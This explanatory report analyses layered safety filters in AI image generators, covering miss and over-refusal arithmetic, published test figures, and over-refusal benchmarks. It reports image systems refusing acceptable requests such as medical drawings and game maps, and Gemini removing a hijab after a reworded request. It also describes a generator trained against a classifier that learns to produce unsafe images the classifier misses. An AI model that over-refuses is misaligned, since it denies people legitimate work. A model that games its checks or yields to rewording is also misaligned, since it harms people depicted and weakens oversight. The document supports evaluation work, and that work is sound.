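In the United States, Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reported that federal law did not protect companies or researchers who test models for this material, and discussed a legal safe harbour. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* notes that testers may instead have to use lawful content and scenarios. A developer could, for example, measure separately how well a classifier detects adult nudity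 and how well it estimates the age of clothed people. Good results on both would be encouraging but would not show how often the classifier catches the illegal combination of nudity and a minor.

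## What happens when refusals and output filters work together?

Most services run several safeguards in a row, and an image reaches the user only if it passes all of them. Adding a safeguard therefore blocks more unsafe images but also more acceptable requests. The size of each effect depends on whether the safeguards make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose one layer misses a share $m_1$ of unsafe cases and another misses a share $m_2$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

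$$m_{12} = m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

If the first layer misses 20% of unsafe cases and the second misses 10%, the first term is 2% and the square root is 12%. If the errors are independent ($\rho=0$), 2% of unsafe cases get through, and with a correlation of 0.5, 8% do. The worst possible result is 10%, which happens when the first layer also misses every case that the second misses. The first layer then adds no protection, because the second would catch the same cases on its own.

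False alarms accumulate instead. If the layers wrongly stop shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of acceptable requests, and these errors are independent, the combined rate is

$$f_{12}=1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2).$$

If two layers wrongly stop 3% and 4% of acceptable requests, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly stop 6.9%. Four independent layers at 3% each would wrongly stop 11.5%. The total is lower when the layers tend to stop the same acceptable requests. If the 3% layer stopped only requests that the 4% layer also stopped, the total would stay at 4%.

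Layers with different designs can still make correlated errors, because some requests are hard for all of them. Suppose half of the unsafe requests are blunt and half are subtle. The first layer misses 2% of the blunt ones and 38% of the subtle ones, and the second misses 1% and 19%. Overall, the first layer misses 20% of unsafe requests and the second misses 10%. If their errors are independent within each half, 0.02% of the blunt requests and 7.2% of the subtle ones get past both layers. That is 3.6% of all unsafe requests, nearly twice the 2% obtained by multiplying the overall miss rates.

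### GPT-4o with and without refusals

OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025 with three main layers of safeguards. The chat model could decline to start the image tool. If it started the tool, text and image classifiers could block the prompt. After generation, a safety reasoning model and classifiers for child sexual abuse material could withhold the picture.

OpenAI tested the filters with and without the chat model's refusals. On conversations that outside testers had written to defeat the safeguards, adding refusals lowered the rate of unsafe output from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the rate of over-refusal from 5.9% to 14.4%. The table gives these failure rates, calculated from OpenAI's scores, along with those for two other test sets, one of synthetic conversations and one of text prompts modelled on real use in sensitive categories.

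| Test set | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, with refusals | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the outside testers' conversations, refusals prevented 36% of the unsafe outputs that the filters had let through, but over-refusal more than doubled. OpenAI does not specify whether it calculated both rates over the same conversations. If it did, the chat model wrongly refused about five extra requests for each unsafe output it prevented, compared with 11 or 12 on the synthetic conversations.

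Most of the change came from violent, abusive and hateful imagery. In the outside testers' 1,266 conversations on these subjects, refusals cut unsafe output from 8.6% to 4.8% and raised over-refusal from 8.3% to 20.5%. The changes were much smaller for erotic content, where unsafe output fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and over-refusal rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. OpenAI's policy allowed violence in fiction and hateful symbols in criticism or teaching, so the chat model's refusals had to depend on context as well as subject. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's head of model behavior, describes the launch as a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas". The chat model may still have been applying the stricter standards of its earlier training.

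Over-refusal rose less on the real-world prompts, by only 0.3 percentage points, and unsafe output fell by the same amount. OpenAI does not give the size of this set, so both changes could be due to chance. It also does not explain why unsafe output was highest on this set. The prompts came from sensitive categories, so 7.1% is not the rate of unsafe output for all images that people request.

OpenAI did not test the chat model's refusals on their own, so it is unknown how strongly its misses correlate with the filters' misses. The results also don't show whether refusals were the best way to prevent the extra unsafe outputs. OpenAI could have made the filters stricter instead. A fair comparison would set the filters to the same 14.4% over-refusal rate and count the unsafe outputs that remained.

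OpenAI deliberately accepted more false alarms from one filter in this system. At launch, it did not allow edits to realistic photographs of children, and a classifier sorted uploads into "photorealistic child", "photorealistic adult" and "no photorealistic person". OpenAI tuned the classifier to choose "child" in doubtful cases. It recognised 97% of the children, but one in five of its "child" labels was wrong. It also failed to label 22% of the adults as adults, and most of them must have received the label "child", because the classifier overlooked only 1% of people altogether.

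The system would have blocked the woman making a birthday card for her father if a grandchild had stood beside him in the photograph, because the classifier returned "child" for any picture that contained both an adult and a child. The policy itself ruled out the edit, so the block would not count as over-refusal.

### Do the prompt check and the image check miss the same cases?

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports measurements of how prompt and image checks work together. The company generated images from prompts designed to elicit policy violations, and a grading model judged each image ten times. For each image the grader found in violation, OpenAI then tested whether the prompt check would have caught it and, separately, whether the image check would have. Data from a live service can't show this overlap, because the service generates no image when the prompt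 check stops a request.

OpenAI ran the test in the standard "instant" mode and in "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before generating an image. It repeated the prompts in thinking mode because the first run produced too few violations to measure the checks precisely.

| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that violated policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
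| Violations the image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violations the prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violations neither check caught | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Undetected violations as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

If the two checks' errors were independent, about 20 violating images would have got past both in instant mode and 56 in thinking mode. The actual numbers were 27 and 58, which gives correlations between the checks' errors of about 0.08 and 0.02. These are far below the 0.5 in the earlier example, so the two checks complement each other well. In instant mode, the image check alone would have missed 87 violations, and the prompt check caught 60 of them.

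The overlap also means that an operator who counts only the cases that reach the image check will slightly underestimate how well it would do alone. In instant mode, the image check caught 87.3% of all violations, but only 129 of the 156 (82.7%) that the prompt check had missed.

The low correlation makes sense because one check uses the request and the other uses the finished picture. A harmless-sounding prompt can still produce a gory image, and some pictures look harmless until someone reads the request. But the true correlation may be higher. If a violation got past the grader as well as both checks, OpenAI counted it as a safe image, so the 27 and 58 exclude any mistake that all three models share. The figures also combine every category of harm, and the checks could overlap much more in some categories than in others.

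The card doesn't report how many safe images the checks would have blocked. OpenAI's headline figure of 99.1% "safe output" in instant mode counts blocked violations as successes and doesn't account for these false alarms.

### A safer generator with almost the same final result

Thinking mode produced violations less than a third as often as instant mode, yet the share of unsafe images that got past the checks was almost the same. This share is the product of two numbers:

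$$q=g\,m,$$

where $g$ is the share of images that violate policy and $m$ is the share of those violations that the checks miss. In instant mode, $0.220\times0.039$ gives about 0.87%. In thinking mode, $0.067\times0.125$ gives about 0.84%. If the checks had still missed only 3.9% of violations in thinking mode, $q$ would have fallen to 0.26%.

OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. Violations fell by 15.3 percentage points, and those caught by the filters fell by the same amount, from 21.1% of all images to 5.8%. On these averages, the model's better behavior removed almost exactly the kind of image that the filters were already catching. This is close to the worst case for two layers, in which one misses only what the other also misses, even though the two filters' errors were nearly independent of each other.

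The prompt check's catch rate fell more, from 77.2% of violations to 47.8%. Perhaps the thinking model recognises and rewrites openly harmful requests, leaving mainly those whose wording reveals little of the harm. Or thinking mode may create new kinds of violation, because it can search the web and add accurate detail. OpenAI does not break down the misses in a way that would distinguish these explanations.

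The final rates are also uncertain because they are based on only 27 and 58 undetected images. The data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.4 percentage points in either direction, so thinking mode could have cut the final rate by nearly half or raised it by a similar amount.

The checks caught violations in 21.1% of instant-mode images and 5.8% of thinking-mode images, so thinking mode more often produced a usable safe picture. Users would notice this difference even if the final rate did not change.

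### What changed in ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI kept the same basic order of safeguards in ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, and changed several of the checks.

| Stage | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request reaches the image system | Safety classifiers check the request | A language model checks the request against policy |
| Before generation | The safety reasoning model checks text and uploaded images | It also analyses the prompt and uploaded images together to detect malicious edits |
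| Before the user sees the image | The safety reasoning model checks the finished image | The same check |
| Afterwards | Automated systems and human reviewers look for biological misuse | The same review |

OpenAI calls the first stage "upstream refusals", but a separate component makes the decision, so it is a system block, not a model refusal. OpenAI says its newer safety reasoning model is trained to reason about a prompt's intent as well as the content policy. The same model checks both inputs and outputs, so a weakness in it could affect both stages at once. The low correlations from Images 2.0 offer little reassurance about this risk, because OpenAI measured them between a prompt-layer model and an image-layer model, not between two checks by the same model.

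Images 2.5 comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI tested both, along with Images 2.0, on a fixed set of prompts designed to elicit violations. With Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts gave safe images, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% gave unsafe images that the user would have seen. Flare had more safe images (79.4%) and fewer blocks (19.2%), but also more unsafe images shown (1.41%). For Images 2.0, the figures were 75.2%, 23.1% and 1.64%. That 1.64% is almost twice the 0.87% in Images 2.0's own system card, so rates from different cards are not comparable.

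The next table gives Sunburst's results by category. The "blocked share" is the fraction of outcomes other than safe images that were blocked, $B/(B+U)$, where $B$ is the blocked percentage and $U$ is the percentage of unsafe images shown.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Blocked share | Unsafe image shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99.4% | 2.07% |
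| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97.1% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96.2% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95.2% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96.3% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 93.8% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78.1% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 93.6% | 2.08% |
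| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95.3% | 1.64% |

The results differ most clearly between sexual content and wrongdoing. Only about one in ten sexual prompts produced a safe image, but the safeguards stopped almost all the rest. Most wrongdoing prompts produced safe images, but when one did not, the user saw the unsafe image more than a fifth of the time.

The percentages for wrongdoing are consistent with 245 prompts that led to 213 safe images, 25 blocks and seven unsafe images shown. The blocked share is based on only 32 cases, so the true value could plausibly be from about 61% to 89%. Even 89% is well below the figure for sexual content. One likely reason is that pictures of wrongdoing can be harmful because of the information they convey rather than how they look, so a classifier has to understand that information.

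### Why the blocked share is not recall

OpenAI's "Unsafe Generation Blocked" share resembles recall but has a different denominator. It includes every adversarial prompt that the safeguards stopped, even those stopped before an image was generated. Nobody knows how many of those prompts would have led to safe images.

If half of Sunburst's blocked prompts would have produced safe images, then out of 1,000 prompts the safeguards would have stopped about 110 unsafe images and missed 11. Their recall would be 91%, lower than the blocked share of 95.3%. The table also combines all the checks, so it doesn't show recall for the prompt check or the output classifier alone. OpenAI could report recall for Images 2.0 because it generated and graded the images before applying the checks.

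None of the changes in unsafe images shown was statistically significant, although the overall rate fell by a third between Images 2.0 and Sunburst. OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which considers only the prompts on which two systems had different outcomes. If the systems are equally safe, each such prompt is equally likely to favour either one. When all $b$ of these prompts favour the same system, the two-sided probability of such a one-sided result is

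$$p=2\left(\tfrac12\right)^b.$$

For sexual content, the percentages are consistent with 193 prompts, with Images 2.0 showing four unsafe images and Sunburst showing one. If Sunburst's one failure was on one of the same four prompts, which is the most favourable case for Sunburst, the systems differ on three prompts and $p=0.25$, far above the usual limit of 0.05. A significant result would require at least six differing prompts, all favouring the same system. The test was therefore too small to detect even a large improvement in most categories, and its results don't show that the systems are equally safe.

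Sunburst's overall rise in safe images and fall in blocks were statistically significant, though OpenAI did not adjust for the many comparisons it made. The best-supported difference between the versions is therefore that more of the adversarial prompts produced a safe image.

### How Google separates refusals from blocks

OpenAI's table for Images 2.5 does not show which layer stopped a request. Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini image generation describes separate signals that software can record:

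| What happened | What the software receives |
|---|---|
| The model refused | Usually a written explanation, with the finish reason `STOP` |
| A filter blocked the prompt | A `BlockedReason` in the feedback about the prompt |
| A filter blocked the result | A finish reason such as `IMAGE_SAFETY` or `IMAGE_PROHIBITED_CONTENT` |

`STOP` marks both model refusals and ordinary finished replies, so to count refusals, a developer has to check that the reply contains no image and then read the text. Software that looks only for safety codes would miss these refusals, and software that treats every missing image as a filter block would wrongly attribute them to the filter. Outside testers can use the same signals to check a pattern like the one in UniSAFE, where the commercial systems appeared to stop image requests only through system blocks.

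Google also lists numerical codes for types of content. Sexual content, violence, hate, celebrities and children have codes for both the prompt and the finished image. Dangerous content, toxic or vulgar language and personal information have codes only for the prompt, while the code for people and faces applies only to the image. Two layers can help more than one only where both check for the same harm. If a harmless-sounding prompt produced a dangerous diagram, the image would have to fall under a broader output code, such as "prohibited content" or "other". The list does not show how well any filter works, and the codes a developer receives depend on which filters are switched on.

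With these signals, an operator could sort test results into five groups: model refusals, prompt blocks, output blocks, safe images and unsafe images shown. To measure overlap as OpenAI did for Images 2.0, the operator would also need to run each layer on requests that another layer stopped. Google can do this internally, but a customer who gets only the first stop signal cannot.

### How filters can hide a weak generator

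A system can show users few unsafe images either because its generator rarely produces them, as with Images 2.0 in thinking mode, or because filters block them afterwards, as in instant mode.

*A Safety Report* describes a similar contrast between two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5. On the T2ISafety benchmark, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results and 40% of Seedream's were safe. The report attributes "implicit sanitization" to Nano Banana Pro, which changes prompts to produce safer pictures, and a "block-or-leak" strategy to Seedream, whose images tend to be highly toxic when its filters fail. These descriptions are based on the products' outward behavior and don't establish how either company built its safeguards.

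When a filter fails, it can expose a weakness that it had hidden. If a fault left 1% of adversarial requests unfiltered, the rate of unsafe images shown, based on the Images 2.0 figures, would rise from 0.87% to 1.08% in instant mode, but only from 0.84% to 0.89% in thinking mode. This calculation assumes that the fault affects requests at random. A fault that disabled the filter for one category could raise the rate much more in that category.

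Filters can also hide a decline in the generator's safety. If a new generator produced twice as many images that violate the policy, and the filters caught all the additional ones, the rate of violations after filtering would stay the same. To notice the change, the developer would need to keep recording how often the generator violates the policy before filtering.

### When one classifier both trains and filters

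Developers can use a classifier as a training reward as well as an output filter. In Han and Lee's learned policy, for example, the reward came from two classifiers that also scored the results. If the operator then checks finished images with a classifier used in training, unsafe images that the classifier misses can go unpenalized during training and also pass the filter.

In an invented example, a generator draws unsafe images for 20% of adversarial prompts before training. The classifier catches 95% of one kind, which accounts for 18 of the 20 percentage points, and none of the other kind, which accounts for the remaining two. Unsafe images therefore reach the user for $0.9\%+2\%=2.9\%$ of these prompts. Training against the classifier then cuts the first kind from 18% to 2% but leaves the second unchanged, so the user's rate becomes $0.1\%+2\%=2.1\%$. The number of unsafe images the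 classifier detects falls by almost 90%, but the number that reach users falls by only about a quarter.

Training could make the final result worse. Images of the second kind earn the full reward, so the generator might learn to produce them more often. If their share rose from 2% to 3%, users would see 3.1%, more than before training.

Neither Han and Lee's study nor OpenAI's cards measured this whole chain. OpenAI's thinking mode shows the same outward pattern. It produces fewer violations, but a larger share of them get past the filters. However, the company does not say which model judged the responses during training, and the pattern would also appear if training only removed the easiest cases. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train two copies of a generator with rewards from different classifiers, apply the same output filter to both, and have people label the images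 that got through. Keeping the filter's classifier out of training should reduce the problem, although two classifiers trained on similar labels could still miss the same violations.

### What users do after a refusal or block

After a refusal, a user may explain the purpose, change the subject, send the same prompt again or leave, and the wording of the message probably affects that choice. If the nurse who asked for a drawing of a breast examination learned that a filter had classed her request as sexual, she could add the medical context. If she saw only a bare error, she might take it for a technical fault and resend the same prompt. Google's category codes let developers explain some blocks, but clear answers also help attackers, as Zhang and colleagues argue.

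Repeated attempts also raise the chance that something unsafe gets through. If each attempt has an independent chance $q$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

At Sunburst's rate of 1.09%, ten independent attempts would give a 10.4% chance of at least one unsafe image. Real attempts are not independent, since some prompts never gave an unsafe image in Friedrich and colleagues' test and a few always did. Even so, a service may want to limit repeated attempts on the same subject, because they can raise the chance of an unsafe image.

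OpenAI's published tests cannot show how users respond to a block. For GPT-4o, the company saved outside testers' conversations and replayed them automatically, so the testers' later messages stayed the same even when the system answered differently. The test set for Images 2.5 was also fixed. An operator could measure users' responses by randomly varying the wording of block messages and recording whether people rephrased, repeated the request or left, and whether their next request was acceptable.

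## How often do safeguards block acceptable images?

Image services available in 2025 refused between 2% and 52% of acceptable prompts that were chosen because they sound riskier than they are. These figures come from *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the first large test of over-refusal in text-to-image systems. One of its prompts asks for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game Minecraft. FLUX1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3 refused it, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated an image.

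### Prompts that only sound dangerous

Cheng and colleagues began with WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for testing chat models, and took the harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse. Gemini 2.0 Flash turned these into image descriptions and wrote variations on them. This produced prompts in seven categories: private individuals, information about organisations, copyright, self-harm, sexual content, illegal activities, and unethical or unsafe actions. For violence and discrimination, the chat prompts were too mild or too odd to provoke a refusal, so Gemini wrote new ones.

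Gemini also removed prompts that had become harmful in the conversion, such as one about forging a signature on a cheque. Because Gemini was checking its own output, people labelled 100 prompts in each category. In every category, more than 92% of the prompts Gemini had passed were acceptable. The team then sent each prompt eight times to Chameleon, the unified model that may refuse too much, and kept those it refused often enough. That left 4,600 acceptable prompts. Gemini rewrote a sample of 1,800 into harmful versions, and 1,785 passed the same checks.

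The table shows results for the 1,800 acceptable prompts and their unsafe counterparts for every system except ChatGPT, which the team tested by hand on 100 prompts per category. A result counts as safe if the system refused or if at least two of three multimodal models judged the picture harmless.

| System | Acceptable prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe results on unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
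| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a safety checker | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

These rates describe hard cases, and GPT-4o's results on more realistic prompts suggest that an ordinary user would meet far fewer refusals. Some of the refusals may also have been justified, since for each system the three judges found harmful content in the pictures from 5% to 11% of the "acceptable" prompts.

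Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between over-refusal and safety, and call the trade-off fundamental. They seem to have treated each system's results in four broad groups of harm as separate data points. Ranking the five systems by their overall averages gives a correlation of only 0.7, because DALL·E 3 through the API was safer than both Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and over-refused less. A developer with a poor filter can therefore improve safety and reduce over-refusal together, and the trade-off applies once the filter is as good as the developer can make it.

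DALL·E 3 refused nearly three times as many acceptable prompts in ChatGPT as through the API, so most of its refusals in ChatGPT came from the system around the generator. There it refused 88% of the acceptable prompts about individuals, which included one for an image of James Bond's driving record. FLUX1.1 Pro, which relies on checking the finished image, refused 86.5% of the acceptable prompts about violence but only 3% of those about copyright.

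On illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused a larger share of acceptable prompts (72.5%) than of unsafe ones (58.4%). ChatGPT showed a smaller gap in the same direction, which could be due to chance. In one pair, a video-game scene about planning drug smuggling was refused, while a realistic scene of smugglers around a map was accepted. An image check might well miss the second because people looking at a map don't look alarming.

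### What newer systems refuse

OpenAI had already replaced DALL·E 3 as ChatGPT's standard image generator when Cheng and colleagues published in May 2025. Google has since released Imagen 4 and the Nano Banana models, and Black Forest Labs has released FLUX.2. However, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* that they could still use DALL·E 3, Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 through APIs in March 2026.

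The closest measurements for 2026 come from tests designed for other purposes. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied stereotypes using 1,831 neutral prompts, such as "A person sprinting on a track field", and requested three images for each. GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3% of the requests, and Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21.2%. The missing images were mostly for prompts linked to race, religion and profession, so safety filters are a more likely cause than technical faults. Because the researchers chose prompts that evoke stereotypes, 21.2% is not Nano Banana 2's refusal rate for everyday requests.

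In *AnimalFarm* (2026), an audit of hateful pictures of animal characters, GPT Image 2 returned images for 66.6% of hateful text prompts, the lowest share of any model tested. The two tests used different prompts, but together they suggest that a system can refuse more hateful requests than other systems without refusing many neutral ones. Text models that refuse more harmful prompts, however, still tend to refuse more harmless borderline ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836 in *SSP-Bench* (2026).

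GPT Image 2 blocks some acceptable images. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that the model refused to draw a game map for an "escape from the mental hospital". It is hard to say how often this happens, because OpenAI measured over-refusal for GPT-4o, with and without the chat model's refusals, but gave no such figure in its later card for Images 2.5.

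Requests that include an uploaded picture may need separate testing. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Gemma 3 refused 4.5% of 1,319 harmless requests sent as text and 15.6% of the same requests with a blank image attached. It refused 29.6% when filler text replaced the image, so the cause may be the extra input rather than anything specific to images. Gemma 3 produces only text, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with an image-editing model.

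### Pictures that arrive but are wrong

Safety training can also make a model worse at requests it accepts. A user who asks for three golden retrievers and gets two dogs has no reason to suspect that safety training caused the error.

Developers usually look for such damage with FID and CLIPScore. CLIPScore gives one number for how well a picture matches its prompt. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 earlier safety methods, all evaluated with one or both measures. Neither measure checks whether a picture shows the right number of objects.

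Yousaf and colleagues used TIFA, a test that turns each prompt into questions about the picture, such as what animal it shows and how many there are. A multimodal model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of correct answers. The test has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column averages attack success over four sets of adversarial prompts and the sexual prompts from I2P.

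| Version | TIFA | CLIPScore | FID | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 67.6% |
| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.2 | 1.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.7 | 0.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 38.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium setting | 73.9 | 25.5 | 21.9 | 59.8% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.9 | 1.2% |

DES retrains the text encoder to move unsafe prompts toward a distant safe point. Its FID is better than the unmodified model's and its CLIPScore is only slightly worse, but its TIFA score is 4.7 points lower. On prompts about food, its TIFA score fell 13 points, from 84.1 to 71.1, although its CLIPScore for food was about the same as for other subjects. AdvUnlearn, which retrains the encoder against adversarial prompts, and Safe-CLIP did worse on every measure of quality, so FID and CLIPScore did show their decline.

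Friedrich and colleagues found that Safe-CLIP barely affected image quality, but they trained a new generator with it from the start. The generator here was trained with ordinary CLIP and then given altered vectors, which may explain the different result. Liu and colleagues' preference training hardly changed FID in their own test, but it lowered Stable Diffusion 2.1's TIFA score by 3.2 points when Yousaf and colleagues tried it.

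Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to what they call semantic collapse, in which the encoder packs the vectors of different prompts too closely together. With $z_i$ as the vector for harmless prompt $i$, scaled to length 1, and $\bar z$ as the average of $B$ such vectors, the spread is

$$S=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2.$$

DES reduced the spread to 80% of its original value, and to 68% for food prompts. It also changed which prompts were closest to each other. To measure this, the researchers listed each prompt's five nearest neighbours before and after the safety training, then divided the number of prompts on both lists by the number on at least one. If three of the five stay the same, the two lists contain seven different prompts, so the score is $3/7$, or 0.43. Categories of prompt with lower scores tended to lose more on TIFA (correlation −0.90).

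Their remedy, SAGE, adds two penalties to the training used for DES. One is $\max(0,\,S_0-S_\theta)$, where $S_0$ is the original encoder's spread and $S_\theta$ the retrained encoder's, so it applies only when retraining makes the vectors less spread out. The other keeps similar prompts similar. The program calculates each prompt's similarity to its 15 nearest neighbours under the old and new encoders, and the penalty is one minus the correlation between the two sets of similarities. Copying the old pattern exactly could restore old links between harmless prompts and nudity. The program therefore shifts the new vectors toward "nudity" before comparing them, which trains the encoder to keep neighbouring prompts similar even after the shift. In a smaller test, leaving out this shift raised attack success from 1.1% to 4.3%.

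Adding the spread penalty alone raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5. This is better evidence for the diagnosis than the correlation, because the researchers changed the spread and the score rose. SAGE did worse on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where it lost 3.4 points instead of 0.9 and attacks still succeeded 12.2% of the time. Both generators are old, and a unified model without a separate text encoder would need a different remedy, but developers of newer models can still use the test.

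### A dress, a hijab and the choice of rule

Every over-refusal rate depends on which requests are judged acceptable. *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (Tech Times UK, October 2026) describes a test that shows how much that judgment can matter. The Guardian asked four assistants to alter AI-generated portraits of women.

| Assistant | Remove the hijab | Remove the dress |
|---|---|---|
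| ChatGPT | Did so | Refused |
| Grok | Did so | Refused, but offered underwear or a "partial reveal" |
| Gemini | Refused, then did so when the request was reworded | Not reported |
| Claude | Had no image tools, and would have declined anyway | Not reported |

ChatGPT explained that removing a dress exposes the body, while removing a hijab only changes a head covering. When pressed, it agreed that showing a woman's hair could violate her privacy or her religious practice. Grok described the hijab edit as a simple change of clothing and hair. Chatbots can't reliably explain why they refuse requests, but both explanations fit a rule against nudity that doesn't cover religious dress. The test was small and the women were not real, so it doesn't show what each product would do with a photograph of a real person. The newspaper ran the test after Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament, posted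 a photograph of a real Muslim woman altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress.

Even a perfect nudity classifier would not have changed ChatGPT's answer, because the edited portrait contains no nudity. Someone has to choose a policy on which edits are acceptable before anyone can measure over-refusal. For example, if a classifier blocked every request to remove a hijab, its over-refusal rate on these requests would be 100% under a policy that treats the hijab as ordinary clothing, and zero under a policy that forbids removing it.

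A rule against removing religious clothing would protect the woman in Odoul's post, but it would also stop a woman from seeing a new haircut in her own photograph. A rule based on consent would separate the two cases, but the system can't verify consent. In its first refusal, Gemini cited the need for permission from real people, although the woman in the portrait did not exist.

Companies also disagree about copyright and celebrities. Hoag and colleagues sent 1,809 prompts for famous people, characters and logos to 14 models. Stability AI's services refused about 1% and Amazon's Titan Image G2 about 50%. Models from the same company had similar rates, which suggests that company policy or shared filters matter more than the individual model. Amazon's and Runway's models refused almost every prompt that named a celebrity or character outright, but rarely refused logos. DALL·E 3 refused logos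 more than anything else. Cheng and colleagues treat educational use of copyrighted work as acceptable, but they also show how to generate different prompts for a provider that allows only the works of dead authors. A refusal that counts as a mistake in their main test could be correct for that provider.

### Strict blocking and permissive rules

The case for strict safeguards is strongest when an image would harm someone other than the user requesting it. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025), an account of a WIRED investigation, describes people using Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into revealing pictures, often without the women's consent. A woman cannot take back an altered photograph once it spreads online, which is a more serious harm than a mistaken refusal that wastes some of a user's time and may leave them without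 a picture.

OpenAI's Joanne Jang argues for a more permissive policy in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, published when GPT-4o's image generation launched. She says companies notice the harm they might cause more readily than the useful images they prevent people from making. Refusals can also insult people by implying that a trait is offensive. Before the policy changed, the model refused requests to make someone's eyes look more Asian or to make a person heavier. Jang also argues that banning swastikas completely could block worthwhile discussion, but she prefers stricter rules wherever minors are involved.

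Strict rules based only on an image's subject affect a few kinds of work most. An art teacher needs classical nudes, a nurse needs anatomical drawings, a newspaper covering a war has pictures with blood in them, and a history lesson on Nazi propaganda teaches less without the symbols. A general-purpose service can't easily tell these users from people who falsely claim the same purpose.

Simple arithmetic shows why one threshold doesn't suit every subject. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $H$ the cost of allowing a harmful one and $B$ the cost of blocking an acceptable one. Blocking is the better choice when $pH>(1-p)B$, or

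$$p>\frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If wrongly allowing an undressing edit is 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking an acceptable edit, the system should block whenever the probability $p$ that the edit is unacceptable is above 1%. If the ratio is four to one for blood in a historical scene, it should block only above 20%. A good classifier can estimate $p$, but the harm of wrongly allowing an image ($H$) and the harm of wrongly blocking one ($B$) are judgements about people's interests. Most disputes between supporters of strict and permissive safeguards are about $H$ and $B$, so better test scores won't settle them.

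OpenAI's Images 2.5 card lists "religious satire" among the things the system should guard against, along with compromising depictions of real people. A block on religious satire would therefore count as a success under OpenAI's policy, though many cartoonists would call it over-refusal.

### Refusing, offering an alternative or changing the request

With a refusal, the user knows the request was blocked but gets no picture, even when only one detail broke the rules. Openly offering an alternative keeps the rest of the picture and lets the user decide whether to accept it. But the alternative may itself break the policy, as Grok's offer to put the woman in underwear shows. *SafeEditor* (2025) presents a unified model that aims to reduce over-refusal by editing unsafe pictures after generation instead of withholding them. A service could use such an editor openly by telling the user what it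 had changed.

Counting only refusals can make over-refusal seem to disappear when a system rewords prompts without telling users. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini reword acceptable prompts so that image systems would refuse fewer of them. ChatGPT's refusal rate on prompts about illegal activities fell from 74% to 3%. But people judged that only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. If both figures apply to the same prompts, between 41% and 44% of requests led to a picture based on what the user meant, up from 26%, and more than half led to a picture of something else.

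Rewriting preserved the meaning of prompts about sexual content more often (66.2%), but Imagen 3 still refused half of the rewritten prompts. A service that rewrites prompts could show users the new wording before generating the image, so they could reject a rewrite that changes their meaning.

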